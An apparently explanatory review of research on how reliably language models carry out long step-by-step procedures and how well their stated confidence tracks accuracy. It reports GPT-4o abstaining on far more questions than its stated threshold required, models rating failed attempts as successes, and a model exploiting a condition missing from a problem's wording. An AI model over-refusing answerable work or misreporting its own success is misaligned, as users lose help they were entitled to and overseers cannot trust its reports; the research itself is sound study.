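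Researchers can also check the formula by doubling the number of steps, which should square the success rate. A model that completes 80% of runs of 50 steps should complete 64% of runs of 100. If the success rate falls faster than this, later steps are less reliable than earlier ones. If it falls more slowly, the average may mix easy and hard cases, the model may have corrected some mistakes, or it may not have needed every step to reach the answer.

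### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues chose a task in which each step is very easy. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In the basic version, the user names one word per turn, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the result. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31, "doubt" is −64 and "cable" is −32, the right replies are 88, 57, −7 and −39. A step counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the total it last reported, so if it wrongly replied −9 to "doubt", the right reply to "cable" would be −41.

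The first experiment tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy were the same at every step, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce this result, so the later steps must have been less reliable than the first.

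Models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long series when they did only one of the two. Their accuracy declined slowly when the user supplied the numbers and they only had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the state, here the running total, while doing other work. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task requires no knowledge beyond the prompt.

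### How a model's mistakes affect its later steps

The decline in step accuracy could be due to the conversation getting longer or to the model's own mistakes accumulating in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Inserting mistakes into the history reduced it further, and more mistakes caused a larger drop. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still did worse after a faulty one.

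Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is pretraining, which trains models to continue a text in the most likely way. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total may be a likely continuation.

Because the score takes the previous reported total as the starting point, a model that corrected an earlier mistake by reporting the true total would fail that turn. But such corrections probably explain little of the result. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn, so they could hardly have recalculated a total from a hundred turns.

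Reasoning models did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all were. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning made these models less likely to continue a pattern. Another is that the software deletes their reasoning from previous turns, so they work on each turn more independently. Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, also stayed accurate for longer when it saw only the most recent turns, which is some evidence for the second explanation. Showing only recent turns works here because the latest total summarises everything before it, which is not true of many tasks.

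Telling a model to check its work helped less. Gemma models that wrote out their steps and rechecked their previous total did better at first, but they filled their context windows sooner, and their performance then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

The frequency of self-conditioning is harder to measure outside such experiments. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. However, an agent may repeat a mistake because it never knew the right action, and researchers can distinguish these cases only with an experiment that changes the history.

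In a separate test, the models received a whole list of words in one turn and could reason before giving the sum. The table shows the longest list that each model summed correctly at least 80% of the time, and the error rate per number that the simple formula would imply from that result.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
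| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

The best models of 2025 could thus execute a simple procedure for hundreds or thousands of steps when allowed to reason. Sums are unusually easy, though, because a model may add the numbers in any order or in groups. Sinha and colleagues therefore also tested models on multiplying chains of 2 × 2 matrices, where the product depends on the order. Without a chain of thought, no model could multiply even two matrices, but reasoning again improved the results greatly.

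### Following a table of rules

A test that uses a finite automaton, or finite-state machine, also removes the arithmetic. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave models a list of rules such as "From cat, on action red, go to desk". The user named an action in each turn, and the model replied with the new state. The words were unrelated, so a model could not guess a rule from their meaning.

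With four states and five actions, larger Qwen models did better, but the largest, with 235 billion parameters, reached only about 50% accuracy over whole runs. The smaller models' accuracy on single turns also fell as the run went on. Self-conditioning could explain this decline, but so could the longer conversation, because Samiei and colleagues did not alter the histories.

Samiei and colleagues then compared two machines with 80 rules each. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 50% after 50 steps on a machine with 2 states and 40 actions, and 100% on one with 40 states and 2 actions. They had expected the first machine to look easier, since a random guess between two states is right half the time. They suggest that models have trouble finding the right rule among 40 that start from the same state.

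This explanation is incomplete. A rule depends on both the state and the action, and in the second machine each action appears in 40 rules, so both lists contain many near-duplicates. The order in which the prompt lists the rules may matter more. The 50% figure is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes task accuracy in two ways. If every state up to that point must be correct, 50% after 50 steps means 98.6% accuracy per step. If only the current state has to be correct, 50% is what a coin toss would achieve.

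Accuracy fell sharply when the user gave two actions at once and the model had to reply immediately. The model did much better with reasoning switched on, when it could write down the state after the first action. No theorem rules out two lookups in a single pass, so this failure is evidence about these trained models, not about transformers in general.

### Arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps

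In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave models two numbers and a numbered list of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions to perform. The table shows one of their five-step procedures, worked through here with inputs $S_1 = 6$ and $S_2 = 2$.

| Step | Instruction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $S_3 = S_1 + S_2$ | 8 |
| 2 | $S_4 = S_3 - S_2$ | 6 |
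| 3 | $S_5 = S_4 / S_2$ | 3 |
| 4 | $S_6 = S_5 \times S_3$ | 24 |
| 5 | $S_7 = S_6 - S_4$ | 18 |

A step in a procedure may need a value from an earlier step, as when step 5 uses a value from step 2. Panda and colleagues varied how far back these values could come from, between one and seven steps, as well as the number of steps, the size of the inputs and the mix of operations. This gave 55 datasets with 1,000 problems each. They tested 14 open models, ranging from a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3.2, with 685 billion parameters.

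Average accuracy fell from 61% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Letting steps reach back seven places instead of one lowered it by 18.43 percentage points. Because accuracy here means that the first answer a model gives is right, the score does not show where a run went wrong. Panda and colleagues therefore also examined the responses and found several kinds of failure. In the example above, they could look like this:

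| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing answer | The model repeats the instructions and never gives a result in the required format |
| Premature answer | It answers 24 before doing step 5 |
| Skipped step | It leaves out step 4, subtracts 6 from 3 and answers −3 |
| Invented step | It adds $S_2$ to the final value and answers 20 |
| Late correction | It answers 24, then changes this to 18 |

The share of responses with the right number of steps fell from 70.88% for the shortest procedures to 46.84% for the longest. The share with too few steps rose from 24.25% to 50.87%. Extra steps were rare at every length. Panda and colleagues conclude that models fail on longer procedures mainly because they don't complete them, and less because of arithmetic errors.

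This conclusion is doubtful because Panda and colleagues prompted the model to execute every step but to output "ONLY the final numeric result" and not to explain its reasoning. A response with few visible steps, or an early answer, may therefore come from a model that followed the prompt. They also note that Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b often answered early but were relatively accurate.

The numbers don't fit the conclusion well either. With 95 steps, 46.84% of responses had the right number of steps, but only 20% had the right answer. If both figures cover the same responses, at least about 27% of all responses, or a third of the failures, had the right number of steps but the wrong answer.

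The prompt also includes instructions not to refuse or call the task too long. A model that detected that a 95-step procedure exceeded its capacity therefore had no permitted way to report it. Where answers are missing in this study, the model mostly repeated instructions or produced irrelevant text, so these cases should not count as abstention.

Some right answers may also have required little execution. According to the paper's formula, each step in the addition-only datasets adds the second input to the running value. The result after 95 steps is therefore the first input plus 95 times the second, which takes one multiplication and one addition to compute. With repeated multiplication, the later steps are far from elementary, because starting from 50 and multiplying by 50 at each of 95 steps gives a number with 164 digits. Models did better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication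 and division.

### Testing the formula on the averages

The success rates of 61% at 5 steps and 20% at 95 steps don't fit a constant step accuracy shared by all attempts. The 61% rate would imply a step accuracy of $0.61^{1/5}$, or 90.6%. A 95-step procedure is 19 times as long, so its success rate would then be $0.61^{19}$, or about 0.008%. The actual rate was roughly 2,400 times as high. Conversely, the 20% rate would imply a step accuracy of 98.3%, and the models would then have solved 92% of the five-step problems instead of 61%.

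Individual models may still follow the formula, because the averages combine 14 very different models and 55 datasets. For example, the formula reproduces both averages if 24% of the attempts have a step accuracy of 99.8% and the other 76% have one of 86.7%. These shares are invented for illustration.

| Steps | Everyone at 90.6% per step | Mixture of 99.8% and 86.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 61% |
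| 25 | 8% | 25% |
| 95 | 0.008% | 20% |

In the mixture, the weaker attempts fail early and nearly all the successes at 95 steps come from the stronger group. An average over different models or problems therefore always declines more slowly than the formula predicts from a short run, even if each model follows the formula exactly. Many other mixtures would fit the two figures equally well, so we can't tell from those figures how the 14 models actually differ.

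Missing answers skew the results in the same direction. If a model often fails to put its result in the required format, it scores low at five steps for a reason unrelated to how hard each step is. The shortcut for repeated addition raises scores on long procedures. When a step can use values from several steps earlier, the final answer may not depend on every intermediate value, so a model can make some mistakes and still get it right.

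Differences in accuracy between the steps of a single run have the opposite effect. If one step has an accuracy of 100% and the next has 80%, the model gets both right 80% of the time, whereas two steps at the average of 90% would give 81%. Over a long run, a few very hard steps can make the run fail much more often than expected from the average step accuracy, as they did in the Checker Jumping experiment by Pushkin and Abbé.

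### Graph algorithms one action at a time

Step accuracy and whole-run results for each model and algorithm allow a better test. In *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models*, Podstawski (2026) trained two small models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion), to choose the next action in six graph algorithms. One is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a starting node to every other node. At each step, it visits the unvisited node with the smallest known distance, then checks whether going through that node gives a shorter route to any of its neighbours.

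The model reads the graph and the current state, and writes one action. An ordinary program applies the action and writes the next state, so the model doesn't have to track the state itself. Podstawski measured step accuracy on states from a correct run. For the whole-run score, the model started from the beginning and continued from whatever state its actions produced. The 150 test graphs had 20 to 30 nodes, and a run took about 25 steps. The table's predicted column applies $p^n$ to the step accuracy, and all figures are percentages.

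| Algorithm | Llama: step accuracy | Llama: predicted | Llama: whole runs | Qwen: step accuracy | Qwen: predicted | Qwen: whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9 | 97 | 97 | 97.0 | 46 | 95 |
| Depth-first search | 99.8 | 96 | 96 | 97.0 | 46 | 94 |
| Greedy colouring | 98.8 | 73 | 80 | 99.2 | 82 | 86 |
| Prim (spanning tree) | 93.9 | 21 | 41 | 87.7 | 4 | 15 |
| Borůvka (spanning tree) | 92.7 | 16 | 21 | 92.9 | 17 | 25 |
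| Dijkstra | 83.5 | 1 | 13 | 86.7 | 3 | 17 |

With Dijkstra's algorithm, step accuracy was 84% to 87%, but only 13% to 17% of the runs had entirely correct distances. The formula predicts an even lower percentage. In every row, the models completed about as many runs as independent errors would allow, or more.

Podstawski attributes the largest discrepancy, in Qwen's breadth-first search, to errors that cluster on a few difficult graphs. The figures support this, since Qwen made an average of 0.77 wrong choices per graph, or about 115 over all 150 graphs, but failed on only seven. If all the mistakes occurred on those seven, there were about 16 on each. The step accuracy of 97% is therefore an average over many easy graphs, where Qwen made almost no mistakes, and a few difficult ones, where it got most steps wrong.

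The scoring also explains some of the difference. A run counts as correct if its final answer matches the reference, so a model running Prim's algorithm can choose the right edges in a different order and still be marked correct.

Errors were also spread unevenly over the run. In the failed runs of Borůvka's algorithm, the first mistake came on average at step 20 or 21 out of about 24. With a constant error rate, it would have come at around step 9. In Dijkstra's algorithm, the first mistake came after only four or five steps. The two algorithms take nearly the same number of steps, so a user can't tell from a single figure for step accuracy when to start distrusting the output.

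Before training, neither model completed a single run correctly in 1,800 attempts, with or without a chain of thought. Results from models this small are weak evidence about what larger ones can do. But the comparison shows that if we estimate how many whole runs will succeed by multiplying a published step accuracy by itself, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### A million moves with voting

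Even very high step accuracy is not enough for a very long procedure. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model with 99.9% step accuracy would typically make its first mistake within the first thousand or so moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues nevertheless completed it without a mistake using GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025).

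The MAKER system makes a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The system keeps sampling responses, counting identical ones as votes for the same answer, until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and a single wrong answer otherwise. A sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead contains some number $a$ of wrong votes and $a + k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{a+k}(1-p)^a$. Exchanging right and wrong votes produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^a(1-p)^{a+k}$. The first is always $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second, and these are therefore the odds of a correct decision. For a run of $s$ steps, the chance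 that every decision is correct is

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Step accuracy | No voting ($k = 1$) | $k = 2$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Each additional vote of lead multiplies the odds of a correct decision by 99 when step accuracy is 99%, and by 999 when it is 99.9%. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1-mini made a mistake on roughly one move in a thousand, and Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. That lead requires at least three responses per move, or more than 3 million in total.

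Voting works only if it is applied to very small pieces of the procedure. If each call produced 100 moves with 99% accuracy per move, 37% of the responses would be entirely correct. With 1,000 moves per call, about 0.004% would be. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The calculation also assumes that repeated samples make independent mistakes. In a preliminary test of 10,000 random moves, no move was wrong in both of two runs. On the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system reduced the problem by discarding responses that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, instead of trying to repair them. Accuracy fell to around 90% once responses exceeded about 700 tokens, so unusual length was a useful sign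 that a response was less reliable.

Sinha and colleagues had found that majority voting on the running total produced only a slight improvement. Voting probably helped less in their experiment because all the samples for a turn continued the same long conversation, including any earlier mistakes, whereas MAKER starts each call with a fresh prompt. MAKER's error rate per move stayed about the same with more disks. In the Apple experiment, where models wrote the whole solution in one response, the first mistake came earlier on larger puzzles. The accumulated text therefore seems a more likely cause of that decline than the number of disks.

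Much of the success comes from the system's designers, who supplied the strategy, made each move one step, chose what information to pass on, and wrote the program that counts the votes and carries the position from one call to the next. They could also measure the model's error rate in advance because they knew the right answer to every move. Meyerson and colleagues supplied these parts to isolate execution, and note that models often suggest the same strategy themselves. They leave open how a system could find such a division into steps on its own. Many tasks also lack a description of the current state this compact.

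MAKER also has no rule for stopping without an answer. It keeps sampling until one answer leads by enough votes, so if a wrong move is more likely than the right one, the wrong move will usually win and the next call will start from a wrong position.

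## Measurements of confidence against accuracy

When repeated samples of the same step disagree, the model may be about to make a mistake. A system like MAKER could stop at that step, but this would help only if disagreement were a reliable sign of error. Researchers have compared agreement between samples and other measures of confidence with accuracy, mostly on factual questions because those are easy to score.

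### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The most direct measure is the probability that the network assigns to its answer. When a model picks one of four numbered options, its next-token probabilities show how strongly it favours each option before it writes anything. For answers in words, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) used the probability of the answer's first token, or the gap between that token and the next most probable one. Some commercial services don't reveal these probabilities.

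A second measure is agreement among repeated samples. Suppose a model is asked ten times which ocean contains the Java Trench, and answers "Indian Ocean" six times, "the Indian Ocean" once and "Pacific Ocean" three times. Counting by exact wording gives three different answers, although two of them mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Simhi and colleagues also used, avoids this by using another model to group the answers by meaning. It is low when most samples fall into one group.

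The third way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed each model a question and the answer it had just given, then had it choose one of ten descriptions of its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This method works with any model, but the model generates the description in the same way as any other text.

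These measures often disagree. In the four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, the correlation between token probability and stated confidence was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Each measure also has its own weaknesses:

- Token probabilities can be far too extreme. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide GPT-4o's raw scores for the options by 4.1, a constant they fitted on 1,000 separate questions. If the model gave one of two options a probability of 99%, this correction would lower it to 75%.
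- A chain of thought makes token probabilities nearly useless. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* points out that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be: C", the token C is almost certain to come next, whether or not C is right.
- Samples can agree on a wrong answer, as they did at the hard steps of Checker Jumping.
- Stated numbers are coarse. In one of that paper's tests, 91% of the figures from models without long reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models.

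The second weakness matters most when a model sorts a list in writing. The last line may have a very high probability because it follows from the line above, even if the model missed a swap much earlier.

Two early papers shaped this research: *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) and *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023). *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) cites the first as evidence that models have meaningful information about what they know, and the second as evidence that the confidence they express is much higher than their accuracy. Both can be true, because a model's confidence can be higher for right answers than for wrong ones and still be too high for both.

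### Confident errors about facts a model knows

A model may be sure of a wrong answer simply because it learned something false. To exclude this explanation, Simhi and colleagues looked for errors on questions that the same model could answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* describes three steps:

1. They asked each question six times, once always taking the most probable token and five times with some randomness. The model counted as knowing the fact only if all six answers matched the reference answer.
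2. They asked again with extra text in the prompt. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob take a test, and the text contains spelling mistakes.
3. If the answer was now wrong, they checked whether the model's certainty was above a threshold, which they had set to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as possible.

In models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. Instruction-trained models were worse. About 20% of these errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the basic version of Mistral, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version. A rule to abstain when certainty is low would miss such errors.

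In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found that models gave wrong answers on 3% to 14% of the facts they knew. Even a prompt that asked for accurate answers could cause an error. Llama 3.1 had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful and "meticulously accurate". The model's certainty was high in 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts. Multiplying the two ranges gives confident errors on roughly 0.3% to 6% of known facts.

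In the follow-up, Simhi and colleagues also tested whether the model contained the facts they had classified as known. They computed the average difference between the network's activations for right and wrong answers, and added it to the activations while the model was answering. This technique, called activation steering, supplies no facts, so it should help only if the network already contains the answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions that the model had got wrong all six times. The difference supports their classification on average, but doesn't confirm individual cases, since most errors on known facts remained.

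Some of the supposed errors may also be right answers. One of the six examples in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series. The paper counts Molly Parker as a hallucination, although she played the role in the 2018 remake. Another example asks for the measure of the number of species in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity", but the model's answer, "species richness", is better. For *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues checked 40 errors by hand and found only one that was essentially correct. However, they checked whether the answers differed from the reference, which would not reveal a question with two right answers.

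### Confidence stated with the answer

The 11 models tested in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* were overconfident by 9 percentage points on average, but their calibration differed greatly between easy and hard questions. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they were very accurate, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

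Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less than accuracy as difficulty changes. In the extreme case, someone who is always 80% sure is overconfident on a test where they get 60% right and underconfident on one where they get 95% right.

The study introduced LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the task. The model is told a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. For a margin of one year, models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the actual probability was 92.0%.

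| LifeEval | Five reasoning models | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Mean probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between the two probabilities | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Extra overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

Difficulty here is 100% minus the best possible chance of being right. The older Claude Haiku 3 came close to the extreme case, since its confidence stayed at around 80% almost regardless of the margin. The reasoning models were nearly calibrated, but LifeEval gives them an advantage because its uncertainty is about when people die, which a model can calculate from population statistics without having to predict its own mistakes.

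Answering the law school problems is closer to executing a procedure, because it requires applying several rules in sequence. The result for these problems probably understates how often models failed, because the study kept only questions for which all 11 models had returned a readable answer. This reduced the set from 230 questions to 86, and the hardest may well have been among those dropped. The study also excluded 54 replies, across all the question sets, in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". Those replies would have been among the most useful for studying abstention.

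### Confidence stated before the attempt

An estimate made before the attempt is more useful for deciding whether to start a long task. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured such estimates on terminal tasks, in which an AI agent types commands to configure a server, repair software or process data. Each model estimated its probability of success from the task description alone. It then made 32 independent attempts, and an automatic test graded each one.

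Suvarna and colleagues compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models on these tasks, with two models of 9 billion parameters. The easier benchmark, TBLite, has 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89. Each predicted rate in the table is the sum of the success rate and the gap that they report.

| Model | Benchmark | Predicted success | Actual success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
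| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 86% | 73% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 80% | 42% | 38 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 77% | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56% | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63% | 22% | 41 points |

On the harder second benchmark, the models' predictions fell roughly 80% to 90% as much as their success rates, so the hard-easy effect explains little of their overconfidence. Most of the overconfidence was already present on the easier tasks. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. Predicting 50% for every task would have scored 0.25 at worst, so the small models' estimates were less accurate than that constant guess.

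Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each estimated an 88% chance of solving a task called token-auth-websocket. GLM-5.2 then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), while Qwen3.5-9B never solved it. The smaller model's estimate did not indicate that the task was beyond its capacity.

Models can still misjudge an attempt after it is finished. Suvarna and colleagues also had each model pick the most promising of 32 finished attempts by Qwen3.5-9B for each task. On TBLite, a random pick would succeed on 42% of the tasks, and a perfect judge would reach 85%. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54% when judging its own attempts, and GLM-5.2 reached 65%. On one task where only one attempt had succeeded, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of the 32 as successes.

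### Ranking problems without knowing the odds

Khaitan and colleagues asked for predictions on much harder problems. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it classified as open and gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It assigned a probability of settling each one, then tried to prove or disprove them all, with access to the web, computation and parallel copies of itself. The researchers excluded 13 problems because someone had already solved them, they were not clear true-or-false questions, or the model had exploited a condition missing from the wording.

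For the other 87, the mean stated probability was 0.617, and the model solved nine, a rate of 0.103. A proof-checking program accepted all nine proofs, although some assume geometric facts that the program cannot yet express.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
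| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model was overconfident in every band, but it solved a larger share of the problems to which it had given higher probabilities. The AUROC, which measures this ordering, was 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or more (24%), compared with 7% of the rest.

Dividing every probability by six would lower the mean to 0.103 and leave the AUROC at 0.714, because the order would stay the same. The Brier score would improve from 0.351 to about 0.09. Stating 10% for every problem would also score about 0.09, so nearly all of this improvement comes from correcting the average probability. When successes are this rare, even a useful ranking can improve the Brier score only slightly.

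The ranking is also uncertain. With only nine successes, a standard approximation puts the AUROC anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.9, and the evidence is weaker still because two of the solved problems shared one argument and three shared another. These doubts don't apply to the gap between 62% and 10%. However, the model chose the problems itself and left out any that it rated below 50%, so the study didn't test whether its lower estimates would also have been too high.

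Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a complete proof. For the problem it rated at 90%, it reduced the conjecture to a set of inequalities that it could not prove, which is a failure of planning or discovery rather than execution.

### Predicting how an algorithm will perform

To estimate its chance of completing a long procedure correctly, a model must roughly predict how the procedure behaves on a given input. Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, tested language models on a related task, predicting how well four causal discovery algorithms would perform when run as ordinary programs. These algorithms use a table of data to infer which variables influence which.

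Venkatesh and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times on each of 13 datasets. Eight language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, predicted a range for each of four performance scores, such as the share of true links that the algorithm would find. The predicted ranges contained the actual mean only 15.9% of the time, compared with 36.5% for randomly chosen ranges. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 39.4%, and GPT-5.2 reached 15.4%.

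The comparison with random ranges is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because it favors wide ranges. On a scale from 0 to 1, a range between two random points covers a third of the scale on average, and a model that always gave the range 0 to 1 would get a perfect score on every measure that uses this scale. Venkatesh and colleagues stress that the models' ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the true confidence intervals. But those intervals reflect only the small sampling error in a mean of 100 runs, and a forecast that includes the model's own uncertainty should be wider. The more informative result is that most models gave specific ranges that were in the wrong place.

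Predictions were also worse on larger networks. On artificial networks made for the study, the ranges contained the mean 20.3% of the time with 12 nodes and 6.2% with 60. There was only one network of each size, so differences other than size could have contributed.

Venkatesh and colleagues attribute Claude's better score to memorised benchmark results, but the evidence for this is weak. Claude did better on the new artificial networks (47%) than on the well-known ones (36%), the opposite of what we would expect from memorisation. They point out that Claude did worse on the artificial networks for one algorithm, LiNGAM, but the samples are small (5 successes out of 16 on the artificial networks, against 17 out of 36 on the well-known ones).

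### Whether confidence affects the decision to abstain

These studies show that confidence contains some information about accuracy, but not whether models use that information when they decide whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues investigated this with multiple-choice questions about obscure facts, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. They tested the models without training them to abstain.

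| Phase | What the model does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chooses one of four options | Confidence when the model cannot abstain |
| 2 | Chooses one of the four, or option 5 to abstain | Whether confidence in Phase 1 predicts abstention |
| 3 | Same as Phase 2, while researchers alter its internal activations | Whether the altered activations change how often it abstains |
| 4 | Abstains if its confidence is below a threshold stated in the prompt | Whether it can apply a threshold |

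In Phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the 1,000 questions. Its corrected token probability from Phase 1 predicted these decisions much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the amount of relevant text on Wikipedia did. At a confidence of about 77%, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. Around this threshold, each additional 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstention by about 12 points.

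GPT-4o's 77% threshold depends on the prompt, which included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A more neutral prompt would probably have produced a lower threshold.

GPT-4o also abstained on many questions it could have answered. It got 637 questions right in Phase 1, but only 300 in Phase 2, when it answered 434. If its answers would otherwise have stayed the same, it would have got about 340 of the 566 declined questions right. That is 60%, compared with 69% of those it answered. GPT-4o made poor use of its confidence when choosing which questions to decline. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for that confidence, so a program that kept the 434 most confident answers should have been over 90% accurate.

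Phase 3 required access to the network's internals, so Kumaran and colleagues used Google's open Gemma 3 27B. They chose 50 questions that the model answered correctly, including 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was slight. They then averaged the internal activations for each group and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make the model less confident.

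| Intervention | Abstained | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| None | 28.2% | |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

The intervention clearly controls whether Gemma abstains. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option (option 5) to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it seems, because the model always chose the option with the highest probability and so abstained exactly when that was option 5. Any measure that includes the probability of option 5 will therefore explain much of the effect. Kumaran and colleagues also derived the direction they altered from the margin between answering and abstaining, so it may partly represent a preference for option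 5 rather than a belief about being right.

In Phase 4, the models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but they didn't follow it exactly. The rule that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's behaviour gives the threshold at which the model abstained half the time. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have the same number in both columns.

| GPT-4o's confidence | Threshold at which it abstained half the time |
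|---|---|
| 70% | 28% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 100% | 82% |

GPT-4o was therefore much more cautious than its instructions required. Other models abstained too rarely. Gemma hardly ever abstained with the same prompt unless the threshold was very high, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and kept one that worked. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in Phase 2.

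The experiment is strong evidence that language models have some usable sense of their uncertainty. In all four models, confidence measured before the model had the option to abstain predicted when it would abstain. Stated confidence improved the prediction further, even though it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the signal was weak in Gemma, whose token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.62. A classifier that read Gemma's internal activations did no better, at 0.59, so better ways of asking Gemma for its confidence probably would not have helped much on these questions.

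The models also had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought, so their uncertainty was concentrated in the choice of one token. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether models use confidence the same way during long reasoning, where an error can occur at any step and a model must also decide when to go back, check a result or give up.

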